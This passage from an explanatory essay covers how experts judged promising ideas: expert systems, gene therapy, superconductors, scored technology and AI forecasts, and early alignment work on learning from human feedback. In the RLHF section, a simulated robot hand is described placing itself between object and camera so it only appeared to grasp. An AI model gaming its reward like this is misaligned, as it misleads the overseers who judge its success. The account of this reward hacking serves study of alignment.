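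The growth came mostly from outsiders rather than from rivals already working in the subfield. About half of the papers by non-collaborators came from people who had published nothing in the subfield before. The eminent scientists do not seem to have blocked outsiders directly. Only three of the 452 had sat on a grant panel of the National Institutes of Health in their last five years, and only three others had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders preferred not to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own subfield. The growth was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially eminent scientist. It also seemed weaker where the scientist's collaborators sat on grant panels or held much of the funding, although that pattern was not always statistically reliable.

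Azoulay and colleagues' finding differs from Planck's claim, which was about opponents who refuse to accept a new truth. They counted papers, which doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. They also found that the newcomers applied newer ideas from elsewhere to the subfield's usual questions and did not overturn what its members believed. Hull's result and theirs can both be true. Established scientists may accept a revolutionary theory about as readily as young ones once the evidence is strong, while a famous scientist's presence discourages outsiders from trying ordinary new approaches.

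It is also unclear how much science gains when the outsiders arrive. They published no more papers in total than before, so part of their new work replaced papers they would have written in other subfields. Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions. They note that a dominant leader may help a young field by giving it shared methods, and that the hope of becoming such a leader may encourage scientists to take risks early on. Still, their data suggest that a subfield led by a famous scientist can miss useful ideas without anyone rejecting them, because the people who might have brought those ideas worked on something else.

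## Ideas that experts welcomed too warmly

Outsiders often avoid a subfield that a famous scientist dominates, but a famous result can attract more people and money than the idea behind it justifies. In the invented example earlier, 500 of the 504 ideas that experts welcomed failed.

Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, followed up 101 papers published in leading basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983. Each paper had clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease, and they checked what had become of that promise by October 2002.

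| Stage reached | Promises | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% |
| A licensed treatment | 5 | 5% |
| Wide use | 1 | 1% |

The one in wide use was ACE inhibitors, a class of drugs that doctors prescribe for high blood pressure and heart failure. The percentages are rough because there were so few successes. If the 101 papers were a random sample from a larger class, the 95% confidence interval for the licensed share would be about 1.6% to 11%.

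### What the count includes and omits

Lovell-Badge (2013), in *How to distort 0.004% of the statistics*, explains how the researchers chose their sample. They searched all 25,190 articles in six journals, including Science, Nature and Cell, for words such as "therapy", "vaccine" and "clinical". From the 562 articles that contained one, they kept the 101 whose abstracts made a clear clinical promise for a technology still at the experimental stage. They did not consider what happened afterwards, so the sample includes the failures as well as the ACE inhibitors.

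The search missed some successes. William Crowley noted in a commentary that papers in the same journals on cloning growth hormone and cytokines, a group of signalling proteins, had led to working treatments. The count therefore measures how often explicit promises were fulfilled, not how often basic research in general leads to treatments. Francis Crick and James Watson's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA contained no promise of a treatment, so the search would have missed it too.

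Other promises were fulfilled after the researchers stopped counting. Regulators later licensed the drug eflornithine for sleeping sickness, and two vaccines against rotavirus grew out of research in the sample. Lovell-Badge estimated that by 2013 at least seven of the 101 promises had led to a licensed treatment, and at least two had led to one in wide use. Nobody had rechecked the 74 that had not reached a trial by 2002.

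Crowley also divided the single widely used success by all of the roughly 25,000 articles, and campaigners used the result to claim that only 0.004% of animal experiments directly benefit human health. Lovell-Badge, writing for an organisation that defends animal research, is right that the figure is meaningless, because nobody had looked at what came of the other 25,089 articles. For the same reason, the study gives a success rate for one kind of welcomed idea, papers that promised a treatment, but can't show whether they did better than papers that didn't.

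"Welcomed" also describes these papers only loosely. Editors and referees at prominent journals accepted them, but the authors themselves made the promises. A yield of 5% is evidence of overenthusiasm only if people expected more, and the study does not record when anyone expected a treatment.

Some of the ideas may have failed for lack of a sponsor. Ideas reached human trials about eight times as fast when the original paper had an author in industry. In *Materializing research promises*, Ioannidis infers that companies mostly develop ideas they have worked on from the start and seldom pick up anyone else's. Companies may also join the projects closest to a usable drug, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations. Ioannidis also suggests that ideas failed because biologists of the period looked for one or a few causes of common diseases that turned out to involve dozens or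 hundreds of genes.

A later study, *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions obtain regulatory approval*, found a similar yield among 281 therapies first tested in animals more than ten years earlier. Half had reached some kind of human study, 40% a randomised trial, and 5% approval. The therapies came from published reviews, so they had already attracted enough research to be reviewed, and the match with the earlier 5% may be partly luck. The approval rate also varied by disease, from none of the 16 therapies for mental health disorders and 1% of the 166 for circulatory disease to 20% of the 15 for cancer.

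Researchers do not seem to have been choosing the best candidates for human trials, at least for stroke. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) cites a study of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals. The treatments that went on to human trials had reduced brain damage in animals about as much as the ones that didn't.

### From demonstration to backlash

Most of those 101 promises faded quietly. A few ideas attract so much enthusiasm that their disappointments damage a whole field, usually in something like this order:

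1. Researchers make a method work strikingly well on a narrow task.
2. They, or people who hear about it, expect the same method to work on the general task.
3. Researchers and companies promise results by a certain date in order to win funds.
4. Money arrives, and people follow it faster than the field can train them.
5. The date passes without the results.
6. Sponsors withdraw, and because they can't easily tell sound work from unsound, they cut both.

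Enthusiasm for cold fusion rose and collapsed within months, because other laboratories could immediately look for the neutrons that fusion should have produced. Alignment researchers' enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating out what a neural network represents internally, has followed some of the same course.

Sponsors can expect results too soon even when every team estimates honestly. Suppose a treatment will take 20 years to develop, and ten teams make estimates that are right on average, with a standard deviation of five years. The shortest of the ten will average about 12 years, so a sponsor who backs the team with the shortest estimate will expect results about eight years too soon. If the teams know how the sponsor chooses, they also have a reason to shorten their estimates.

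### The expert system that worked

In the 1980s companies and governments invested heavily in expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules. The most persuasive example of these systems was R1, later called XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its VAX computers. Customers chose from about 400 components, and someone had to add any missing ones and work out how to arrange them all in the cabinets. Digital had tried several times to automate this job with ordinary software and failed.

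In *The Formative Years*, John McDermott describes building the first version of R1 at Carnegie-Mellon University, which took about three months of one person's work. It had about 250 rules. One of them, in outline, made the program check for panel space if it was placing modules in a cabinet, the next module was a certain kind of terminal interface, and there were enough free slots. In April 1979 about 60 people at Digital watched R1 configure simple orders and received it with "guarded enthusiasm".

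McDermott guessed that this version of R1 had half the knowledge it needed. It had about a third, since handling the special cases took 750 rules. Digital then tested the program on its 50 most recent orders, with six experts checking the output. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and concluded that the program would probably do the job better than people, whose attention lapses. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

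The people who welcomed XCON were right about the program itself, but McDermott's own 1981 account already contained two reasons for caution about other tasks. First, XCON could place components in an order that never required it to undo an earlier step, so it did not have to search through alternatives. Many tasks that need expertise don't allow this. Second, McDermott and Digital had almost started with the PDP-11, an older range of computers with more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. He thought that if they had, Digital would probably never have adopted the program.

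The program also needed constant upkeep.

| Date | Approximate number of rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| About a year after Digital took delivery | 1,000 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

By 1987 about half of XCON's rules were changing every year and the program was becoming harder to alter, as Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. Those changes came to about a dozen rules every working day. Digital could cope, but only after it had trained specialists for the job. Its first maintenance team needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie-Mellon before it could take over, according to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside the company. Digital later gave recruits to this work a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

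Most firms that wanted an XCON of their own had neither the ideal task nor the staff. Commercial investment reached about $1 billion a year by 1985, according to Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026). Several start-ups sold "shells", expert systems without the rules, but these sold poorly because customers had to write the rules themselves, which was the expensive part. The finished systems couldn't learn and were unreliable on cases slightly outside their rules. Even a good system might save little, because it often did only a small part of a professional's work. Diagnosis, for instance, takes up little of a doctor's time.

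### A warning that changed little

Experts were already discussing the danger in 1984, when Drew McDermott of Yale University (not the McDermott who wrote XCON) chaired a panel at the American artificial intelligence conference on whether expectations were too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the published version of that discussion. McDermott described a worst case, which he did not think very likely, in which the Fifth Generation failed, the start-ups collapsed, funding ran out and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects.

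Roger Schank, also of Yale, saw the danger in large companies, which were setting up artificial intelligence groups staffed by people with little training in the subject. When the groups disappointed them, the companies' presidents would complain to senior Defense Department officials. Schank blamed himself too. Ten years earlier, a colleague had told him that he was promising too much, and he had replied that he could probably do it all in ten years, but he had not. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University described the second step of the cycle almost exactly, saying that people saw a few systems and assumed that all it took was "more of the same".

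John McDermott, who developed XCON, disagreed with the premise. He argued that customers who got a useful program that fell short of their hopes would learn from the experience and keep paying for research. That is a reasonable view of a customer like Digital, whose program saved it money. But when an audience member said he could see no successful expert systems apart from XCON, McDermott named several and admitted that he didn't know how much most of them were being used.

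Drew McDermott's unlikely scenario was close to what happened. Senator writes that both commercial investment and research funding fell sharply in the late 1980s, and that researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" in their proposals. The technique survived as an ordinary feature of database software. Many experts, then, were never overenthusiastic about expert systems, or had stopped being so by 1984, but other people made most of the decisions about money. Ron Ohlander, who represented the Pentagon's research agency on the panel, said "We're pretty much riding the whirlwind" and doubted that anybody could do much about it.

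### What the Fifth Generation left behind

Japan's Fifth Generation project also went through the last steps of the cycle. It employed about 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). *Computer Chronicles Revisited 24* recounts that Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who had warned Americans that the project threatened their industry, later told The New York Times that "no one is using the technology".

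Specialists who assessed the technical work were more favourable. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised the project for showing that formal logic could serve as one framework for designing both machines and software, and for large gains in speed from parallel processing. Another *Evaluation Report* lists among the project's effects the training of hundreds of young Japanese researchers and the research programmes that America and Europe started in response. The training was a real benefit, but the foreign programmes are better evidence that the enthusiasm spread than that it was justified.

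The best-known aim of Japan's Fifth Generation project was to build computers that respond to ordinary speech. Such computers are now common, but they arrived decades later than the planners expected, and they run neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text and sound rather than the logic programs the project relied on.

### Gene therapy

In September 1990, doctors at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave the first officially approved gene therapy to Ashanthi DeSilva, a four-year-old girl whose cells could not make an enzyme that the immune system needs. They took white blood cells from her, used a modified virus to insert a working copy of the gene for that enzyme, and returned the cells to her blood. Her health improved, but she kept receiving injections of the enzyme, so nobody could say how much the new gene had contributed.

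By June 1995 a federal committee had approved 106 plans for gene therapy trials, and companies were thought to be spending more on the field than the NIH was. A panel led by Orkin and Motulsky found that nobody had yet proved a benefit to patients, and it explained why the trials had taught so little. Very few cells took up the new gene, and many investigators had no proper controls and had not defined in advance what would count as success. Nobody had permanently cured a genetic disease in an animal by treating its body cells either, though one might have expected that step to come before so many human trials.

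Orkin and Motulsky's panel thought the enthusiasm for gene therapy was also crowding out other research. Statins, which lower cholesterol, came from years of research into how the body regulates it. The panel suggested that if researchers had found the faulty gene in the climate of 1995, they might have gone straight to gene therapy and never discovered statins.

The panel wanted more work on delivering genes, and it wanted gene therapy to compete with other research for grants without its own review panels. It did not recommend that the NIH withdraw. It also warned that overselling could cause a backlash. According to Brown, in *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*, industry researchers resented the report's tone, particularly because the panel had criticised companies for using trials to attract investors.

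Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old who was controlling an inherited liver disorder with diet and drugs, volunteered for a gene therapy safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. In September 1999 researchers gave him a high dose of a virus carrying the missing gene, and he died four days later of a massive immune reaction. Regulators suspended the university's gene therapy trials, and an NIH working group's report, *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), recommended changes to how researchers review trial plans and report serious harm. Soon afterwards doctors in Paris and London corrected a fatal immune deficiency in a group of infants, the field's first clear success. Five of the 20 children then developed leukaemia, because the virus had inserted the gene next to others that promote cancer.

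Funding and reputations suffered, but some researchers kept working on delivery, as the panel had advised. The panel had asked, among other things, for viruses that could carry genes into cells that no longer divide. James Wilson, who had led the institute where Gelsinger died, spent the following years looking for better viruses, and his laboratory found one that reaches nerve cells.

American regulators approved their first three gene therapies in 2017. Two treat blood cancers by adding a gene to the patient's own white blood cells, much as DeSilva's doctors had done. The third restores some sight to people with a rare inherited form of blindness. In 2019 regulators approved a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that often kills infants. That treatment uses the virus from Wilson's laboratory. Two treatments for sickle cell disease followed in 2023.

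Gene therapy would have counted as a failure under the rule that Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues used, because twenty years after DeSilva's treatment in 1990, neither American nor European regulators had licensed a gene therapy. But in 1995, Orkin and Motulsky's panel had pointed out that bone marrow and organ transplants took more than two decades of frequent failures to become accepted. That comparison was a good guide to the timing, since approvals of gene therapies began a little more than two decades after 1990.

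### High-temperature superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only when it is cold enough. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911, and by the early 1980s the best known material still had to be kept within 23 degrees of absolute zero, which in practice required expensive liquid helium. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller of IBM's Zurich laboratory found a ceramic that began to superconduct at about 35 degrees above absolute zero. Within a year American teams had found another that worked at 93 degrees, warm enough to cool with liquid nitrogen, which is cheap and boils at 77.

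Physicists quickly checked Bednorz and Müller's claim of high-temperature superconductivity. In March 1987 thousands of them packed a meeting in New York that went on until the early morning. In July President Reagan announced a national programme to commercialise the discovery, amid talk of levitating trains and power lines that waste no electricity. Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize that October, a year after publishing their result.

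The discovery of high-temperature superconductors was real and deserved its Nobel Prize, but the forecasts of rapid use were too optimistic. The materials are brittle ceramics, and a useful wire has to be flexible and hundreds of metres long. The ceramic is also made of many small crystals, and current passes easily between them only if they line up. The current that can cross a boundary without resistance falls roughly tenfold for each ten degrees of misalignment, so a sample with randomly oriented crystals carries very little. A strong magnetic field reduces the current further, and most of the planned uses were magnets.

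Engineers eventually solved the alignment problem by growing a thin film of the ceramic on a metal tape that guides the crystals into place. Producing the tape in useful lengths took about twenty years. Since then it has been used in a few short power cables, research magnets of record strength, and a powerful magnet that a fusion company tested in 2021. Hospital scanners, the largest market for superconducting magnets, still mostly use the older metal wire.

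Experts in 1987 could have tempered their expectations by looking at the history of older superconductors. Engineers had needed about fifty years to get from Onnes's discovery of superconductivity to strong superconducting magnets.

### Wrong about the idea or wrong about the date

Experts who welcomed superconducting ceramics and gene therapy were right that the ideas could work but wrong about how soon. Other ideas that experts welcomed were false. In 1994 Nature announced on its cover that variants of one gene explained 75% of the inherited variation in bone density. According to Ioannidis, the paper collected more than 1,000 citations, and researchers tried over 100 times to repeat the finding. Three years later, the original team admitted a laboratory error, and a study about 100 times as large as the first eventually found that the gene explained less than 1%.

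Expert systems are harder to classify because the answer depends on how broadly one describes the idea. Supporters were early if the idea was that computers could one day match specialists, but wrong if it was that people could get them there by writing enough rules. Describing an idea more vaguely afterwards can make a wrong idea look merely premature, so a useful test is whether the later success uses the method that people originally welcomed. Gene therapy passes this test, since doctors still treat disease by putting working genes into patients' cells.

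The two errors are much harder to tell apart while the idea is still failing. One useful sign comes from Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, who found that promising findings that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years seldom led to one later. Gene therapy never went that long without a published human study. Each of its disasters also revealed a specific fault that researchers could work on, such as the immune reaction to a particular virus, whereas believers in cold fusion have had no comparable fault to fix.

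Whether an idea is unsound or only premature matters less to someone who has to rely on it by a fixed date. Gene therapy was a sound idea, and a researcher who joined the field in 1990 and stayed could have seen it work before retiring, but that didn't help a patient who needed it in 1995.

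## Scored forecasts: how often experts were right about new technology

The 101 papers that described a promising treatment gave no dates or odds, so we can't measure exactly how overenthusiastic they were. Forecasts with a stated event and deadline are easier to judge, and a complete list of them includes the failures as well as the successes. Publishing a list also fixes the wording in advance, whereas reporters recorded several versions of Rutherford's moonshine remark.

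### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a book based on work at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. It listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the 20th century. According to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, Kahn's biographer called the book "the fundamental text" of futurology.

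In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the list's forecasts good and timely, and more than half of the innovations had not appeared by the end of the century.

The result is poor on any ordinary reading of "very likely." If the phrase meant 80%, about 80 of the innovations should have arrived on time, and if their outcomes were independent, chance would seldom have moved that total by more than eight. Some of the misses may have arrived late, and the panel had to judge whether loosely worded innovations had happened. Coefficient Giving's reviewer nevertheless found the grading method reasonable.

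Albright advised forecasters to look for sustained trends in underlying technologies, in which growing capability allows more complex uses and falling costs let more people contribute. Such trends tend to keep themselves going.

A later study was more favorable. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, examined forecasts that several authors had made in the 1990s about the military technology of 2020, and found their accuracy "respectably high". This doesn't show that military forecasters are better than Kahn and Wiener were, because the study appeared two years before 2020 and the graders had to judge some technologies that were still unfinished. Armed forces also pay for much of the technology, which makes some of these forecasts closer to plans. Kott and Perconti warn that assessments by different groups can be impossible to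 compare when their methods differ.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts are more informative when they include probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Someone who knows the base rate can be perfectly calibrated by repeating it for every proposal, so calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster can tell which proposals are more likely to succeed.

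The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards telling good proposals from bad ones. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose that three advisers judge the same ten proposals, of which three will succeed.

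| Adviser | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30% for all ten | Yes | 0.21 |
| Ben | 60% for five, including the three successes, and 0% for the rest | Yes | 0.12 |
| Cara | 90% for the same five as Ben, and 10% for the rest | No | 0.17 |

Ada's score, for example, is (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10. Her forecasts match the overall success rate but don't help in choosing between proposals. Cara is badly overconfident about her favourites, but she scores better than Ada because she picked out the right five. Cara and Ben favour the same proposals, so a funder deciding which to pursue would do equally well with either, though Ben's forecasts would be much safer for someone deciding whether to rely on a proposal.

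### Has AI always been oversold?

In a review for the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources of many old predictions about artificial intelligence. The review tested the popular belief that experts have constantly overpredicted AI, which leads many people to conclude that current forecasts are probably too optimistic as well.

Some prominent people were too optimistic about computers between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion in science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

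Other famous examples are weaker than they look. People often quote Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in much manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was unreliable, for example calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

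The best evidence of what ordinary specialists thought is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near artificial intelligence. When asked how long computers would take to show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The first group was clearly wrong, and the second was also too early, because no such machine existed by 2022. Still, nearly three-quarters of respondents expected a wait of more than 20 years, even though enthusiasm for the field was near its height. Respondents don't seem to have given confidence levels, so nobody can calculate their calibration.

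After about 1973 experts became much more cautious. Muehlhauser knew of only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, and he thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems for narrow tasks. The commonly used collection of 65 forecasts is also a poor sample of expert opinion. Three groups supplied 46 of them: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Most early AI papers contained nothing about the pace of progress, and researchers who expected it to be slow had less reason to write about it.

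Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that efficient pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable function. Two years later he wrote that simulating the brain's nerve cells had a long-range future, but that he didn't expect spectacular results within a decade or two. Both remarks have held up very well, and collections of foolish predictions leave out accurate ones like these.

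Muehlhauser also reviewed the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which some historians describe as badly misinformed. Muehlhauser expected to agree with them, but after reading the report he judged Dreyfus's criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers had hardly answered them. Dreyfus invited misunderstanding by often writing that a digital computer could not do something when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time. Muehlhauser says he can't know whether the report would have persuaded him in 1965, without fifty years of hindsight.

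### Forecasts that were too cautious

More recent forecasters have erred in the other direction. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people gave probabilities on questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to be settled, out of 172. Four of these were about AI tests, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

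| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold level at the Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The experts did better than the superforecasters on that question, but neither group did well. Scoring all four as yes-or-no forecasts gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58, both much worse than the 0.25 anyone would get by always answering 50%.

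If the four outcomes had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the forecasters made one large mistake that affected all four forecasts. The questions also favour optimists, since someone who always predicted spectacular progress would have a perfect score on them.

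Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

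Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. The group's median forecast beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median also beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would identify the people whose views of long-term risks deserved most trust, but it found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and those views.

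### Five conjectures in one month

Complexity theorists study how much computing time it takes to solve problems. They can rarely prove that a problem is hard, so they make assumptions about hardness and derive other results from them. In October 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic settled five of these assumptions.

| Assumption | What it claimed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | Finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n² steps | False |
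| All-pairs shortest paths | Finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps | False |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) | The time needed for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables | False |
| Strong ETH (SETH) | For harder versions of that problem, no method is much faster than trying every combination | False |
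| Unique Games Conjecture | For certain simple equations, even if 99% can hold at once, making 1% hold is as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast solution | True |

*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reproduces a document that William Gasarch of the University of Maryland, who shares the blog with Lance Fortnow, wrote about two years earlier but had not posted. In the document, he called the first three assumptions widely believed and said that he believed them too. He now scores himself one for four, counting Unique Games as a success. But the document doesn't mention Unique Games, so he is zero for three on the beliefs he wrote down.

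Theorists were much less united about the other two. *Truth vs Proof* (Windows on Theory, 2012) reported no consensus on whether the Unique Games Conjecture was true. In *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, Aaronson (2026) writes that Moshkovitz, his wife, spent years trying to prove the conjecture and never doubted it, even while many of her colleagues did. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow said theorists could not be completely confident in SETH and Unique Games, but would probably not disprove them "in the near future". SETH was disproved ten years and eight months later, so whether his forecast was wrong depends on what "near" meant.

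Ryan Williams of MIT did best. In *MIT Complexity Theorist*, an interview from before the refutation, he told Peterman that he was on record as not believing SETH. He had also found his disbelief useful, because each failed attempt to refute the hypothesis gave him ideas that solved other problems. Those ideas would have been a reason to try even if SETH had been true.

In 2018, Williams published numerical probabilities for major open questions. He gave 80% to P and NP being different, which would mean that some problems with quickly checkable answers can't be solved quickly. He cautioned, in a remark quoted on Computer Science Stack Exchange, that the numbers were "nothing too rigorous" and that their relative sizes mattered more. Fortnow replied in Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018) that the remaining 20% was nearly 20% too high. The question is still open, so nobody can score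 either forecast yet. In *The Second P =? NP Poll*, Gasarch recalls polling 100 theorists on P and NP in 2001, and their answers can't be scored yet either.

The forecasters' reasons are easier to assess than their numbers. Williams argued that researchers keep finding surprisingly fast algorithms, while proofs of hardness almost always confirm what people expected. Fortnow answered that such arguments pick out the surprises and ignore the many theorems that went as expected, and that there had been no surprise on the largest scale since the early 1990s. The results of October 2026 refuted his second point. His warning about selection is sound, and it applies to those results too.

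The five outcomes are not five separate tests. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that SETH implies ETH, so the algorithm that refuted ETH refuted both. One paper refuted both 3SUM and the shortest-paths assumption. Gasarch also gave the same main reason for believing in ETH, 3SUM and shortest paths: many people had looked for faster methods and failed. If theorists had been 90% sure of each, they would have expected to be wrong about all three one time in a thousand if the three were independent, but one time in ten if they were all true or all false together.

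The conjectures that get settled aren't a random sample either. A single algorithm can refute an assumption that a problem is hard, but proving the assumption means ruling out every possible algorithm, which theorists don't have the tools to do. A proof of ETH, for example, would also prove that P and NP differ. The hardness assumptions that are true will therefore mostly stay open, and theorists will get no credit for believing them. OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open problems, and the model solved about 10% of them, according to Aaronson. Nobody can infer from the solved problems how often the field is right about the rest.

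Some of the failures were also very narrow. The new method for 3SUM takes about n^1.9992 steps instead of n². For a list of a million numbers, that saves about 1%, even if each step takes no longer than before. The assumption as theorists stated it is false, but the looser belief that the problem takes *roughly* n² steps has not yet been disproved. Gasarch has suggested weaker replacements, such as that no method for 3SUM takes fewer than about n^1.5 steps. He gave no probability for it, so settling the question will show whether he was right but not whether he was calibrated.

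## How early proposals in AI alignment have been judged

Nobody can score opinions of alignment agendas the way Gasarch scored his beliefs about hard problems, because no agenda has conclusively succeeded or failed. We can observe how experts' opinions of an agenda changed and how much experts agree, but neither shows who was right.

### Learning from human feedback

It is hard to write down a rule that scores good behaviour. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and four colleagues, most of them at OpenAI and DeepMind, published a way for a machine to learn the score from people, in a paper called *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their method repeats four steps:

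1. A program tries out some behaviour.
2. A person watches two clips of it, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
3. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict the person's choices.
4. The program changes its behaviour to earn a higher predicted reward.

If the reward model gives the two clips totals of A and B, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability e^A / (e^A + e^B). Totals of 2 and 1, for example, give 73%. When the person's choices don't match the predictions, training adjusts the reward model.

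A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. The method can also fail, because it rewards whatever looks good to the person judging. OpenAI reported that a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it had succeeded.

The method in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" worked, machine learning researchers welcomed the paper, and NeurIPS accepted it. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote it, saw the method as one step in a larger plan for supervising systems that are better than people at a task. The plan was to combine many systems that each imitate a careful human. Specialists disagreed about this plan from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, objected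 that the hard part of the problem was hidden in how those systems would interact.

OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In January 2022 it released InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, and in November it released ChatGPT. DeepMind and Anthropic built chatbots in much the same way.

In August 2026 Richard Ngo, who had worked on safety at DeepMind before joining OpenAI, began publishing retrospectives that revived an old dispute over whether early alignment work had served safety or capability. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) argues that this work differed very little from what a far-sighted person would have done if they had wanted only to make AI more capable.

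In a defence that Ngo quotes, Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue, without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ngo answers that OpenAI's labellers preferred the small InstructGPT model's answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Ngo describes the larger model as already trained on good examples, but OpenAI's paper describes it as plain GPT-3, so the gap combines the benefits of examples and human comparisons. The same paper contains better evidence for Ngo, since people also preferred models trained with comparisons to models of the same size trained on examples alone. Ngo also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who had expected RLHF to fail on his company's chatbot and later concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

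Christiano also argued that holding the method back would have made later progress more abrupt, because people would have underestimated language models for longer and then rushed to catch up. Ngo replies that safety researchers used the same argument to defend speeding up one input to AI after another, including algorithms, investment and public understanding, each time assuming that a shortage of something else would slow progress later. The argument could be right about one input but not about all of them. Neither can show what would have happened if nobody had developed the method, and Ngo says he can't reliably tell whether the acceleration was bad for the world.

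Learning from human feedback is so widely used that it is clearly transformative. Its value for alignment has not yet been shown, because people can reward only what they are able to judge. Anthropic now uses AI systems for part of the judging, and Ngo thinks the better form of supervision that supporters expected to follow never really arrived. The people who welcomed the 2017 paper as good machine learning were right, but it is not yet known whether others were right to welcome it as a route to safe AI.

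### Agent foundations

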